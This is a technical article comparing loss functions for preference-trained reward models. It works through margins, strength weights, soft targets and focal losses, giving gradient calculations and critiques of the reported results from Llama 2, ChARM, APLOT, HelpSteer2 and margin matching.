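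The developers trained the helpfulness reward model with each schedule and without margins, and measured accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons:

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margins | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margins | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

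The benefit is largest on the clearest pairs, as expected from the gradients. Small margins provide most of it. Tripling them gained only 0.3 points on the clearest pairs and lost 0.7 on the least clear, so the average fell slightly. The developers considered the clearest pairs the most important for improving the chat model, so the margins look more useful than they do from the average alone.

An average difference of half a point is still very small. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 batches, covering both helpfulness and safety. Even if all 14,000 had been about helpfulness, the sampling error of an accuracy near 63% would be about 0.4 points. The three models were tested on the same comparisons, so the differences between them are more precise than that error suggests, but the table gives only one figure per model and no repeated runs.

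A histogram of test scores showed that the margins also pushed scores toward the two extremes, in what the report calls "a binary split pattern", and that large margins strengthened the split. This is the inflation from the 75% example across a whole dataset. The developers warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to this shift and recommended further work on calibration.

*UltraFeedback* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset of that name, also presents a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained with margins based on differences between ratings. The model's training data combined several datasets with different rating scales, so the developers rescaled the margins to lie between 0 and 1 to keep training stable. They set the margin to 0 for datasets with rankings but no ratings.

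### Llama 3: the margin removed

A year later, Meta dropped the margin term for Llama 3 but otherwise kept Llama 2's reward model objective. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes the change to "diminishing improvements after data scaling".

That brief explanation is plausible. If annotators agree on clear pairs and split on close ones, the standard loss produces wider score gaps for clear pairs once the network has seen enough similar comparisons. With strength ratings, the network can learn this difference from fewer comparisons.

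The mix of data may also have mattered. For Llama 2, the share of pairs rated "negligibly better or unsure" rose from batch to batch, as improved models wrote answers that were harder to tell apart. Those pairs had a margin of zero, so the margin term affected a shrinking share of the data. For Llama 3, the developers filtered out pairs with similar answers.

### Setting margins from the model's own text predictions

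Strength ratings cost money, and annotators who agree on which answer is better may still disagree on how much better it is. Several researchers have therefore computed margins automatically. An early attempt, *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024), adjusts the margin during training according to the reward model's confidence. According to Chittepu and colleagues, the margin is the average reward gap in the current batch, so it grows as the scores spread out.

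Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, take the margin from a different output of the same network. Their reward model judges how well a chatbot plays a character. Besides the scalar head, it keeps the original output that predicts the next token. For each answer they compute the next-token loss, which is low when the network finds the text likely and high when it does not. The Act-Adaptive Margin is

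M = next-token loss of the rejected answer − next-token loss of the chosen answer.

M is large when the network assigns the chosen answer a much higher probability as text than the rejected one, which Fang and colleagues interpret as confidence in the label. It is negative when the rejected answer is more likely. For a pair with a gap of 1, setting M = 2 raises the gradient magnitude from 0.27 to 0.73, while for a pair with a gap of −1, setting M = −2 lowers it from 0.73 to 0.27. The method therefore strengthens training where the text probabilities agree with the label and weakens it where they disagree. This should reduce the harm from wrong labels, but it also weakens training on correctly labeled pairs that are difficult for the network.

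The formula sums the loss over all tokens, so a long rejected answer gets a larger margin regardless of its quality. Averaging over tokens would remove most of that effect.

The full training loss also includes the ordinary next-token loss, multiplied by 0.01, to preserve the network's ability to write in character. Fang and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 4,600 expert-labelled pairs for the attractiveness of a character and 4,900 for consistency with the character's background. They tested it on characters it had seen in training and on new ones. The complete system also adds training pairs from unlabelled data. Average accuracy was:

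| Training | Consistency | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 56.5 | 55.1 |
| Margin only | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| Margin and next-token loss | 68.6 | 66.4 |
| Complete system | 69.4 | 68.2 |

The advertised gain of 13 points is the difference between the first row and the last. The margin alone accounts for 8.5 points on consistency and 6.4 on attractiveness, which is still large. However, the baseline scored only 50.8% and 52.0% on new characters, barely better than guessing.

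A more ordinary test gave a smaller gain. With the same base model and the 80,000-pair Skywork dataset, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 87.4% with the standard loss to 90.5% with the adaptive margin. More than half of the increase came from the Reasoning category, which rose from 88.0% to 94.8%. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions, the average rose from 66.8% to 68.1%, but coding gained 7 points while mathematics lost almost 11.

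The comparison lacks a model trained with the standard loss and the next-token loss but no margin, so some of the three-point gain may come from the next-token loss rather than the margin. In results that Li and colleagues reproduce from an earlier paper, adding a next-token loss to the standard loss raised a smaller model's RewardBench score from 64.5% to 66.8%.

### Larger margins for harder pairs

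Li and colleagues reverse the rule used in Llama 2 by giving the largest margins to pairs that the reward model has trouble separating. Their method, APLOT, recalculates the margins for every batch using optimal transport, a technique for matching two collections of items so that a chosen total, such as distance, is as small as possible.

First, it compares each chosen answer in the batch with every rejected answer, including answers to other prompts. Each combination gets a cost of

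0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × (1 − σ(score difference)),

where similarity compares the network's hidden states for the two texts. If the similarity is 0.9 and the scores are equal, the cost is 0.70. If the similarity is 0.4 and the chosen answer scores 3 points higher, the cost is 0.22. Second, an algorithm distributes the weight of each chosen answer over the rejected answers so that the total cost is low, with a small extra term that favours spreading the weight evenly. Third, the margin of a pair is the sum of the costs for its chosen answer, each multiplied by its weight. Finally, that margin goes into −log σ(d − m).

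It is hard to tell what these margins measure. The score differences compare answers to different prompts, but training on preference pairs sets no common score level across prompts. The scale is also unclear. As the method is written, each chosen answer has a total weight of 1/N in a batch of N pairs, and no cost exceeds 1, so no margin can exceed 1/N. Li and colleagues list a batch size of 128, which would keep every margin below 0.01 and hardly change the loss. Their code presumably rescales the weights.

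For the main comparison, they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 40,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback dataset and tested it on held-out pairs from the same source and on three other benchmarks:

| | Unified-Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| Constant margin of 1 | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 66.1 |
| APLOT | 73.8 | 81.3 | 75.2 | 74.1 |

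These gains are large, but Li and colleagues took the first two rows from an earlier paper and ran only the third themselves, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. Their RewardBench figure is also higher than the mean of their four category scores, 73.2.

With a stronger base model, the advantage almost disappears. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with APLOT on the Skywork dataset scored 92.1% on RewardBench, compared with 91.8% for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size and 92.5% for Skywork's own 8-billion-parameter reward model in the same table. Training the Skywork model further with APLOT gave a reported 94.4%, although the four category scores average 93.4%. The table includes no Skywork model given the same extra training with the standard loss, so the effect of the margin can't be separated from that of more training.

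### Comparing one preference with another

People often find it easier to compare two things than to grade each one. Chittepu and colleagues apply this to preference strength. An annotator looks at two preference pairs, say A over B and C over D, and decides which preference is stronger. The prompts can differ. If the first preference is stronger, the model's current gap between C and D becomes the margin for A and B:

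−log σ( gap(A, B) − gap(C, D) ).

If the gap is 0.8 for A and B and 1.2 for C and D, the difference is −0.4 and the gradient magnitude is 0.60, compared with 0.31 without a margin. The gradient shrinks as the gap between A and B grows past 1.2. Training holds the gap between C and D fixed in this step, because otherwise it could lower the loss by making the model rank C below D. Early versions were unstable because the margins could grow without limit, so the researchers limited them to between 0 and 10 and computed them with a slowly updated copy of the model.

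The formula would work for a reward model, but Chittepu and colleagues tested it only in DPO, where the gap comes from the policy's own probabilities. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback and used the dataset's ratings to decide which preference in each comparison was stronger. In the "iterative" version, every pair appears as the stronger preference equally often, each time against a weaker one. In the "random" version, they draw two pairs at random and label them, so strong preferences appear as the stronger one more often. The results, averaged over six runs, were:

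| | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 71.2 | 75.5 |
| Constant margin of 1 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| Margins from ratings | 71.9 | 77.5 |
| Compared preferences, iterative | 80.0 | 76.7 |
| Compared preferences, random | 71.1 | 78.9 |

(Their overall RewardBench score gives more weight to categories with more tasks, so it is not comparable with the figures above.)

The iterative version gained almost nine points on UltraFeedback, mainly on weak preferences, while its accuracy on strong ones fell. On RewardBench it did well in Chat but lost six points in Reasoning. The random version gained nothing on UltraFeedback but had the best overall score on RewardBench. Both versions trained on twice as many examples as the others, but this does not explain the gains, because a second epoch lowered every baseline's accuracy.

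The method is meant for datasets without ratings, so the more relevant test used new judgements. Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini compare preferences drawn from a sample of 5,000 pairs, and trained the random version on its answers. Accuracy on UltraFeedback was 63.0%, against 62.8% without a margin. On RewardBench, all methods scored between 73.1% and 73.8%. The method has not yet clearly improved accuracy with labels that a developer could realistically collect.

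### The margin or the added information?

A margin that varies between pairs shifts the loss and also adds information that the preference labels lack. A constant margin only shifts the loss, so it gives a cleaner measure of the shift's effect.

That effect looks small on ordinary data. A constant margin of 1 left accuracy unchanged in Chittepu and colleagues' main experiment. In the results that Li and colleagues reproduce, it raised accuracy by one or two points on three of four tests and lowered it slightly on the fourth. A margin may be more useful when labels are noisy. When Li and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels in a training set of 20,000 pairs, a constant margin raised average accuracy on three tests from 72.4% to 74.0%. The increase fits the gradient calculation, in which a margin reduces the weight of wrong labels relative to easy, correct ones, but nearly all of it came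 from one test.

Information about preference strength helps, but not reliably. In Chittepu and colleagues' main experiment, margins based on ratings beat a constant margin by 0.7 points on UltraFeedback and 1.7 on RewardBench. In the sample of 5,000 pairs, they did worse on UltraFeedback than no margin. Fang and colleagues tried margins set by GPT-4o, a much larger model than the one they were training. RewardBench accuracy rose by 0.8 points and JudgeBench accuracy fell by 0.6. If outside information were the main source of the gains, GPT-4o's margins should have done better than the small model's own.

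The largest gain on UltraFeedback does not seem to depend on correct information about strength either. Chittepu and colleagues randomly reversed 10%, 30% and 50% of the labels that mark one preference as stronger than another. At 50% the labels are random, yet the accuracy of the iterative version rose slightly. In a second test, they made errors more likely when the two preferences were close in strength. At the highest noise level, two preferences whose strengths differ by 2 points keep the correct label only 53% of the time. Accuracy reached 84.3% at that level, compared with 80.6% at the lowest. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the noise keeps the model from overfitting to weak preferences. The random version used the same loss and gained nothing on this test, so the gain itself could come from the moving margin or from how often each pair appears in training. Training with the standard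 loss on the same resampled pairs would help separate these explanations.

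## Strength weights and soft targets: other ways to use how much better an answer is

Llama 2's developers subtracted the strength rating from the reward gap, which makes the rating an offset. Chittepu and colleagues did the same with their compared preferences. Strength can also enter the loss as a multiplier, or as a target, a probability that replaces the certain label. With m for the strength and t for a target between 0 and 1, the three forms are:

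| Strength enters as | Loss for one pair | Gradient toward a wider gap |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | −log σ(d − m) | σ(m − d) |
| Multiplier | −m log σ(d) | m(1 − p) |
| Target | −t log σ(d) − (1 − t) log σ(−d) | t − p |

Only the last gradient can turn negative, in which case training narrows the gap.

### Multiplying the loss by the rating

*HelpSteer2-Preference* introduced the multiplier form for reward models. Researchers at NVIDIA asked annotators whether the preferred answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other, coded the replies as m = 1, 2 and 3, and trained with

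−m log σ(d),

which they call the Scaled Bradley-Terry loss.

A pair with m = 3 adds three times its ordinary loss to the total, just as three copies of the pair would. Training with strength weights therefore amounts to repeating the strongly preferred pairs. A dataset with 100 pairs of each strength behaves like one with 600 pairs, half of them rated "much better". (The match is exact only if all the copies fall in the same batch, because the network changes between batches.)

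The weight sets no minimum gap. A strongly preferred pair pulls harder than a slightly preferred one, but the loss on both keeps falling as the gap widens. For a pair with m = 3, the offset and the multiplier compare as follows:

| Reward gap d | Loss, offset | Loss, multiplier | Gradient, offset | Gradient, multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
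| −1 | 4.02 | 3.94 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| −3 | 6.00 | 9.15 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

The NVIDIA researchers argue for the multiplier by comparing loss values. At a gap of 1, the model already ranks the pair correctly, but the loss is 2.13 with the offset and 0.94 with the multiplier. They warn that a loss as high as 2.13 could move the model away from a correct prediction. At a gap of −3, where the model is badly wrong, the multiplier gives the higher loss, 9.15 against 6.00.

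The first half of this argument is weak because the network is updated using the gradient, not the loss value. At a gap of 1 the two gradients are almost equal, and both widen the gap. The offset could do harm only indirectly, by taking up a larger share of the batch. The second half holds, since the gradient for a badly misranked pair is almost three times as large under the multiplier as under the offset. The two gradients are equal at a gap of about 0.85. The multiplier gives the larger gradient below that gap, and the offset does above it.

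Weights also raise the average size of the gradient. With plain gradient descent, doubling every weight would have the same effect as doubling the learning rate, so if both losses are trained at the same learning rate, larger steps could make the weighted loss look better than it is. The NVIDIA researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each loss and chose a lower one for the scaled loss than for the standard loss.

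### Do strong preferences contain fewer errors?

The researchers also argue that the scaled loss should tolerate annotation errors better. Annotators rarely mistake a much better answer for a much worse one, so most wrong labels should be on slight preferences, which get the least weight. Suppose half the pairs are slight preferences with 20% wrong labels and half are strong ones with 5% wrong labels. If slight preferences get a weight of 1 and strong ones a weight of 3, wrong labels make up 12.5% of the pairs but only 8.8% of the total weight.

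This is plausible, but the researchers assert it without measuring error rates at each strength. Llama 2's reward models agreed with annotators far more often on clear preferences than on doubtful ones, which fits the claim but would also happen if close pairs were simply harder to judge.

Strength weights make wrong labels among strong preferences more harmful. A mislabelled strong pair with a gap of −3 has a gradient of 2.86. This is 20 times the gradient of a correctly labelled strong pair with a gap of 3, the same ratio as under the standard loss, but 60 times that of a correctly labelled slight pair with a gap of 3.

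A strength weight is also only as reliable as the rating behind it. The NVIDIA researchers measured agreement between annotators with a weighted kappa, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.489 on the raw ratings, and they take this as a sign that it is hard to agree on both which answer is better and by how much. They then kept the three most similar ratings for each pair, and dropped pairs whose three ratings still spread over more than two points or whose average rounded to zero. Kappa rose to 0.878, partly because removing ratings that disagree necessarily raises agreement.

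### When a strong minority outweighs a mild majority

Weighting labels by preference strength doesn't change the best reward gap between two answers, A and B, if strength is unrelated to which answer people prefer. Labels favoring A then have the same average weight as labels favoring B, so the weight cancels out. The best gap does change if people who prefer one answer feel more strongly than those who prefer the other.

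Suppose 75% of annotators slightly prefer A, with weight 1, and 25% strongly prefer B, with weight 3. With d as A's score minus B's, the average scaled loss is

0.75 × 1 × [−log σ(d)] + 0.25 × 3 × [−log σ(−d)].

Both terms now have a coefficient of 0.75, so the slope is −0.75(1 − p) + 0.75p. It is zero at p = 0.5, so the best gap is 0, compared with 1.10 in A's favour under the standard loss. The weighted loss adds up the weights of the preferences for each answer instead of counting the preferences, and here the two totals are equal. In general, the best gap is the logarithm of the ratio of A's total weight to B's.

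Replacing the weights with offsets, here margins of 1 and 3, gives a different result. The best gap is then 1.71, still in A's favour. Even a much larger margin for the minority could not reverse the order here. When the scores are equal, the minority's total gradient is at most 0.25, because each label's gradient stays below 1, while the majority's is at least 0.375. Replacing an offset with a multiplier can therefore change which answer scores higher.

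Whether a developer should want this depends on what the ratings mean. NVIDIA's guidelines told annotators to choose "much better" if one answer is correct and the other isn't, and "slightly better" if the difference is minor or a matter of taste. Under those instructions, how strongly annotators prefer an answer is often informative in a way that counting votes misses. If three annotators find answer A a little friendlier and a fourth notices that it recommends twice the safe dose of a medicine, the fourth should count for more.

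The case for strength weights is much weaker on matters of taste or politics. People who feel strongly are not necessarily better informed, and annotators use rating scales differently. Someone who marks every preference as "much better" gets three times the influence of a colleague who marks the same preferences as "slightly better". A developer could reduce this problem by rescaling each annotator's ratings to the same average before using them as weights. Equal weights are the safer default for a system meant to reflect what most users prefer.

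The tie in the example would not occur within a single pair of NVIDIA's training data, because of how the researchers combined the ratings. If three annotators slightly prefer A and one strongly prefers B, the three most similar ratings are the slight ones, so the pair enters the data as a slight preference for A and the vote for B is discarded. With only two slight votes for A and one strong vote for B, the ratings spread over four points and the researchers drop the pair. Across pairs, however, strong preferences can still outweigh a larger number of slight ones. If many pairs slightly favour longer answers and fewer pairs strongly favour shorter ones, the same network parameters have to fit both, and each strong preference counts three times as much as a slight one.

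### Weights of 1, 3 and 10

Nothing requires "much better" to count exactly three times as much as "slightly better". Yang, Qu and Tan (2024), in *INF Outcome Reward Model*, describe a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained with a steeper scale. They took the 80,000 pairs of the Skywork dataset and had GPT-4o rate how much better each chosen answer was, from 1 to 3. They then replaced the values 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 3 and 10. (Despite the model's name, its loss is the pairwise loss with a multiplier.)

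In a dataset with equal numbers of each rating, switching from the first scale to the second raises the strongest preferences' share of the total weight from 50% to 71%. In the example above, a weight of 10 for the strong minority puts B ahead by 1.20. A minority with strong preferences needs more than 25% of the votes to outweigh a majority with slight preferences when its weight is 3, but only a little over 9% when its weight is 10.

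GPT-4o supplied all the strength ratings here, so the results aren't affected by annotators using the scale differently. But the steep weights amplify GPT-4o's own errors. If it tends to rate well-formatted answers as much better, the pairs that reflect this bias count ten times as much in training as pairs rated slightly better.

Yang, Qu and Tan state that the steeper scale performed better, but they publish no comparison with the original scale. Their model ranked first on RewardBench in December 2024. It also had a larger score head with a hidden layer, and its final parameters were the average of two trained models, so the ranking does not show how much the strength weights contributed.

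*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the scheme as a baseline for judging role-play dialogues. Six experts had labelled answers as good, normal or bad. A pair gets a value of 1 if both answers have the same label, 3 if the labels are adjacent, and 10 if one answer is good and the other bad. With these weights, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reward model rose from 70.4% to 71.0%, or from 73.8% to 75.3% when the training data also included general preference pairs.

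The paper calls this value a "margin" and lists the trained model as a Bradley-Terry model "w/ Margin", but its formula multiplies the loss by the value. A reader who skips the formula would count these results as evidence for additive margins, and someone who copied the values into an additive loss would get very different training. For a pair with a gap of 3 and a value of 10, the multiplier gives a gradient of 0.47, which falls quickly as the gap widens. An additive margin of 10 gives a gradient of almost 1.00, which stays above 0.5 until the gap reaches 10.

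### Soft targets

The third form changes what the model has to predict. The standard loss treats every label as certain. A soft target t gives the chosen answer only a probability of being the better one, and the loss becomes

−t log σ(d) − (1 − t) log σ(−d).

The first term has slope −t(1 − p) and the second has slope (1 − t)p. Their sum is p − t, so training widens the gap with a force of t − p. The force is zero when p = t, which gives a best gap of log(t/(1 − t)), finite for any target below 1. As with the 100 annotators, one pair with a target of 0.75 has the same effect as the average of 75 votes for one answer and 25 for the other.

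For the five pairs used earlier, targets of 0.9 and 0.75 give:

| Reward gap d | t = 1 (standard) | t = 0.9 | t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.047 | −0.053 | −0.203 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.169 | 0.019 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.250 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.631 | 0.481 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.853 | 0.703 |

A negative entry means that training narrows the gap. Every entry in a column is lower than under the standard loss by the same amount, 1 − t. This reduction is relatively small for a badly misranked pair, but it is enough to make the entry negative for an easy one.

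The simplest version, uniform label smoothing, gives every pair the same target. With t = 0.9, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is log 9, or about 2.2. Training narrows any larger gap, which prevents the unlimited widening caused by a single label treated as certain.

Smoothing only slightly reduces the gradient from a wrong label. A mislabelled pair with a gap of −3 keeps 90% of its gradient, while correctly labelled pairs with gaps near 2.2 have almost none, so the wrong label's share of the batch's gradient can grow. Smoothing helps when the network memorises a wrong label, because it limits the gap learned in the wrong direction to 2.2.

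Uniform smoothing also sets the same target gap of 2.2 whether the chosen answer is barely better or far better. If annotators are split, it shrinks their preference further. With 75% in favour of A, the effective target is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, and the best gap falls from 1.10 to 0.85. Smoothing keeps the answers in the same order, but the model's preference rates no longer match the annotators' unless they are corrected for it.

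### Where should the target come from?

A separate target for each pair can encode the strength rating. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) set the target to 0.75 when annotators call an answer slightly better and to 0.5 for a tie. They object that the usual binary labels discard both kinds of information. Ties are useful under this loss because a target of 0.5 moves the two scores closer together. NVIDIA's researchers, by contrast, excluded the 22% of their pairs with an overall rating of zero, reasoning that such uncertain preferences might add noise.

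A rating of strength can differ from the probability that people prefer an answer, though. Everybody may slightly prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, so the correct target is close to 1 even though the preference is weak. The correct target is close to 0.5 when two equally large camps each strongly prefer a different answer. Liu, Pan and colleagues propose telling annotators that the label stands for the share of people who would agree. The label then estimates the probability that the loss uses as its target, but annotators have to predict other people's opinions as well as state their own.

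*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) tested soft labels on the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences. During ordinary training, the loss on these pairs fell faster than on the rest while the validation loss rose, a sign of overfitting. An adaptive margin alone helped only a little, because the differences were already large. Soft labels seemed to help more, and combining the two worked particularly well. The two methods need not conflict, because if the margin m shifts both terms of the soft loss, the best gap for a soft target t is m + log(t/(1 − t)), which is finite but still grows with the strength of the preference.

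### Margin Matching Preference Optimization

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, calculate each target from the difference between two quality ratings. If m is the chosen answer's rating minus the rejected answer's, the target is

t = σ(k × m),

where k is a scale that the developer chooses. (The paper writes it as γ, but it has nothing to do with the focal exponent.) The target then goes into the soft loss above.

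In their illustration, the prompt asks for an acrostic poem on the letters ABC. One poem fits and gets a rating of 10. Another ignores the letters and gets a 1, so its difference from the first is 9 and the target is about 0.95. A third follows the letters but is plain and gets a 7, so its difference from the first is 3 and the target is about 0.7. The standard loss would use a target of 1 for both comparisons.

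The loss is lowest at p = t, so the best reward gap is exactly k × m. Training therefore converts rating points into reward points at a fixed rate. A squared-error loss with a target gap of k × m would do much the same, but here the gradient never exceeds 1. The targets for three answers are also consistent, because rating differences add up just as reward gaps do. A constant margin and uniform smoothing lack this consistency.

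The targets depend heavily on the scale k. At k = 0 every target is 0.5 and the model learns nothing. At k = 0.5, rating differences of 1 and 3 give targets of 0.62 and 0.82. At k = 2.2 they give 0.90 and 0.999, so the loss differs much from the standard one only for pairs with the closest ratings. Kim and colleagues chose the scale by accuracy on validation data, which is a sensible way to get good rankings but does not guarantee that 82% of people would prefer the higher-rated answer when the target is 0.82.

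They trained reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had rated the answers from 1 to 10. In 42% of the pairs the ratings differ by a point or less, so softening close preferences affects a large part of the data. On RewardBench, accuracy was:

| | 2B, standard | 2B, margin matching | 7B, standard | 7B, margin matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.4 | 96.1 | 96.9 | 96.1 |
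| Chat-Hard | 49.8 | 49.6 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Safety | 51.1 | 55.6 | 74.4 | 77.8 |
| Reasoning | 64.1 | 68.6 | 70.2 | 64.1 |
| Older preference datasets | 58.6 | 58.7 | 60.3 | 64.8 |
| Average | 63.6 | 65.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |

Margin matching has the better average at both model sizes, but the results favour soft targets only modestly. The changes within categories are inconsistent across sizes. In Chat-Hard, the larger model gained five points and the smaller one gained nothing. In Reasoning, the larger model lost six points and the smaller one gained more than four. The average also includes a fifth category, test pairs from older preference datasets. Without it, margin matching's advantage on the larger model shrinks from 1.3 points to about half a point.

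The evidence on overconfidence is stronger, though it comes from DPO. Kim and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 80% confident in a group of predictions and gets 70% of them right, the error for that group is 0.10. On the older preference datasets, margin matching reduced the error of a 7-billion-parameter model from 0.198 to 0.097. In the third epoch of training, the gaps on validation pairs rose sharply with the standard loss but stayed moderate with margin matching, as expected, since margin matching has a finite best gap.

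Margin matching needs a rating for every answer, and ratings miss some preferences. In NVIDIA's data, the difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings has a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference. But when two answers had the same rating on the five-point scale, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Margin matching would give those pairs a target of 0.5 and train the model to score the answers equally.

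For data without ratings, Kim and colleagues suggest estimating the difference in quality from how similar the texts are. They assume that if two answers are very similar, one can be only slightly better than the other. In UltraFeedback, similarity falls as the rating difference grows, but with a lot of scatter. The estimate would treat a correct proof and a copy with one wrong sign as almost tied, because the texts are nearly identical. APLOT also measures similarity, but it gives similar answers a larger margin so that training pushes their scores further apart.

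## Focal losses: shifting weight toward hard pairs, or away from them

A focal loss needs only the preference label, whereas strength weights and soft targets also need a rating of how clear each preference was. It multiplies each pair's loss by a factor computed from the model's current prediction, so the same pair can count heavily early in training and hardly at all later. The usual factor shrinks the loss on pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently. A more recent variant instead shrinks the loss on misranked pairs, because training seldom corrects them.

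### A flood of easy examples

*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced focal loss for networks that find objects in photographs. Such a network checks about 100,000 locations in each image, but only a few contain an object. Background locations can outnumber objects by 1,000 to 1, and most are easy to recognise.

Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 at 100,000 background locations and 0.1 at 100 object locations. Under cross-entropy, the gradient magnitude is 0.01 at each background location and 0.9 at each object location. These magnitudes sum to 1,000 for the background and 90 for the objects, so training mostly makes the network slightly more confident about background it already classifies correctly.

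Preference data has no rare class of this kind, because every pair contains one chosen and one rejected answer, and the order in which they are listed doesn't matter. Easy pairs could still dominate the gradient, but only if they far outnumbered hard ones. Suppose every correctly ranked pair has a gap of 3 and every misranked pair a gap of −1. If the model ranks 70% of the pairs correctly, the misranked 30% still supply 87% of the total gradient under the standard loss. The correctly ranked pairs would supply more than half only if they made up more than about 94% of the data.

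Accuracy was about 63% for Llama 2's helpfulness reward model and 71% in Chittepu and colleagues' DPO experiment, so datasets like these are far from the imbalance in object detection, where easy examples vastly outnumber hard ones. Such an imbalance is more plausible when a developer pairs a strong model's answers with a weak model's, or trains for several epochs on the same data.

### The gradient with γ = 2

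For a preference pair, the focal loss is

−(1 − p)^γ log p,

where p = σ(d) and the focal exponent γ is zero or more. At γ = 0 it is the standard loss. At γ = 2, a pair with p = 0.9 keeps only 1% of its loss, while a tied pair keeps 25%.

The factor changes with the gap too, so the derivative has two parts. Differentiating with respect to p gives

γ(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p − (1 − p)^γ / p.

The slope of p with respect to d is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two and reversing the sign gives the gradient magnitude:

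(1 − p)^γ × [(1 − p) − γ p log p].

The second term in the brackets is positive because log p is negative. It comes from the factor itself, since widening the gap lowers the loss both by raising p and by shrinking the factor. If a developer's code treats the factor as a fixed weight during differentiation, that term disappears and the magnitude is (1 − p)^(γ+1). For the same five pairs as before, γ = 2 gives:

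| Reward gap d | Standard loss | Focal loss | Focal ÷ standard | Focal, factor held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.0003 | 0.007 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.053 | 0.20 | 0.019 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.298 | 0.60 | 0.125 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.768 | 1.05 | 0.391 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 1.127 | 1.18 | 0.864 |

The easiest pair now has almost no gradient. The gradient of the pair at −3 is about 3,600 times larger, compared with 20 times under the standard loss. If the pair at −3 is mislabeled, the wrong label gets the same extra weight. Lin and colleagues describe focal loss as the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of examples with large errors in case they are outliers.

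Misranked pairs gain little gradient in absolute terms. Their gradient exceeds the standard one only when the reward gap is below about −0.86, and it peaks at 1.13. Tied pairs, which are also hard, lose 40% of their gradient. If the focal factor is treated as a constant during differentiation, every gradient is smaller than the standard one, and tied pairs keep only a quarter of theirs. Two programs described as using a focal loss with γ = 2 can therefore train quite differently.

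The weaker gradient on tied pairs also limits how large γ can be. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, warn that for γ of 7 or more the gradient is close to zero once p reaches about 0.5, so training can fail while the predictions are still ambiguous. Reward models can run into this problem early because many pairs start with a reward gap near zero, which puts p near 0.5. At γ = 7, a tied pair gets less than 5% of the gradient it would get under cross-entropy.

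In the detection example, a focal loss with γ = 2 cuts the background's total gradient from 1,000 to 0.3 and raises the objects' total from 90 to 110. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, was 31.1 with a class-weighted cross-entropy loss, 34.0 with a focal loss at γ = 2, and 32.2 at γ = 5.

They also tried a different formula, which at one setting amounts to cross-entropy at a temperature of 0.25. That setting scored 33.9, so lowering the temperature alone produced almost the whole gain. Cross-entropy at a lower temperature is therefore a natural control for any test of a focal reward model, although changing the temperature made almost no difference to Skywork-Reward.

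### Focal loss compresses the scores

In the earlier example, 75 of 100 annotators prefer A to B. With γ = 2, the average focal loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.41, which corresponds to a predicted preference rate of 60%.

This number follows from how focal loss scales the gradient of each label. At p = 0.60, each label for A has 0.41 times its standard gradient, and each label for B, which has probability 0.40 under the model, has 0.80 times its standard gradient. The 75 majority labels therefore count as about 30 labels and the 25 minority labels as 20, so the majority makes up 60% of the weighted total. Focal loss treats the dissenting labels as hard examples and gives each one about twice the weight of a majority label.

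Other preference rates shrink as well:

| Share preferring A | Best gap, standard loss | Best gap, focal loss | Predicted share, focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.15 | 54% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.82 | 69% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.10 | 75% |

The focal loss preserves the order, and in this range its gaps are about 0.37 times the standard ones. It therefore scales all gaps by nearly the same factor, whereas a constant margin stretches small gaps more than large ones. The gaps for three answers also remain nearly consistent. For example, if 75% prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the best gaps add up to 0.82, which is the best gap for the 90% who should prefer A to C. If the focal factor is held fixed during differentiation, the loss has exactly the same effect as a temperature, and every best gap is one third of the standard one. As with a temperature, a developer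 who trains a policy on these scores has to retune β.

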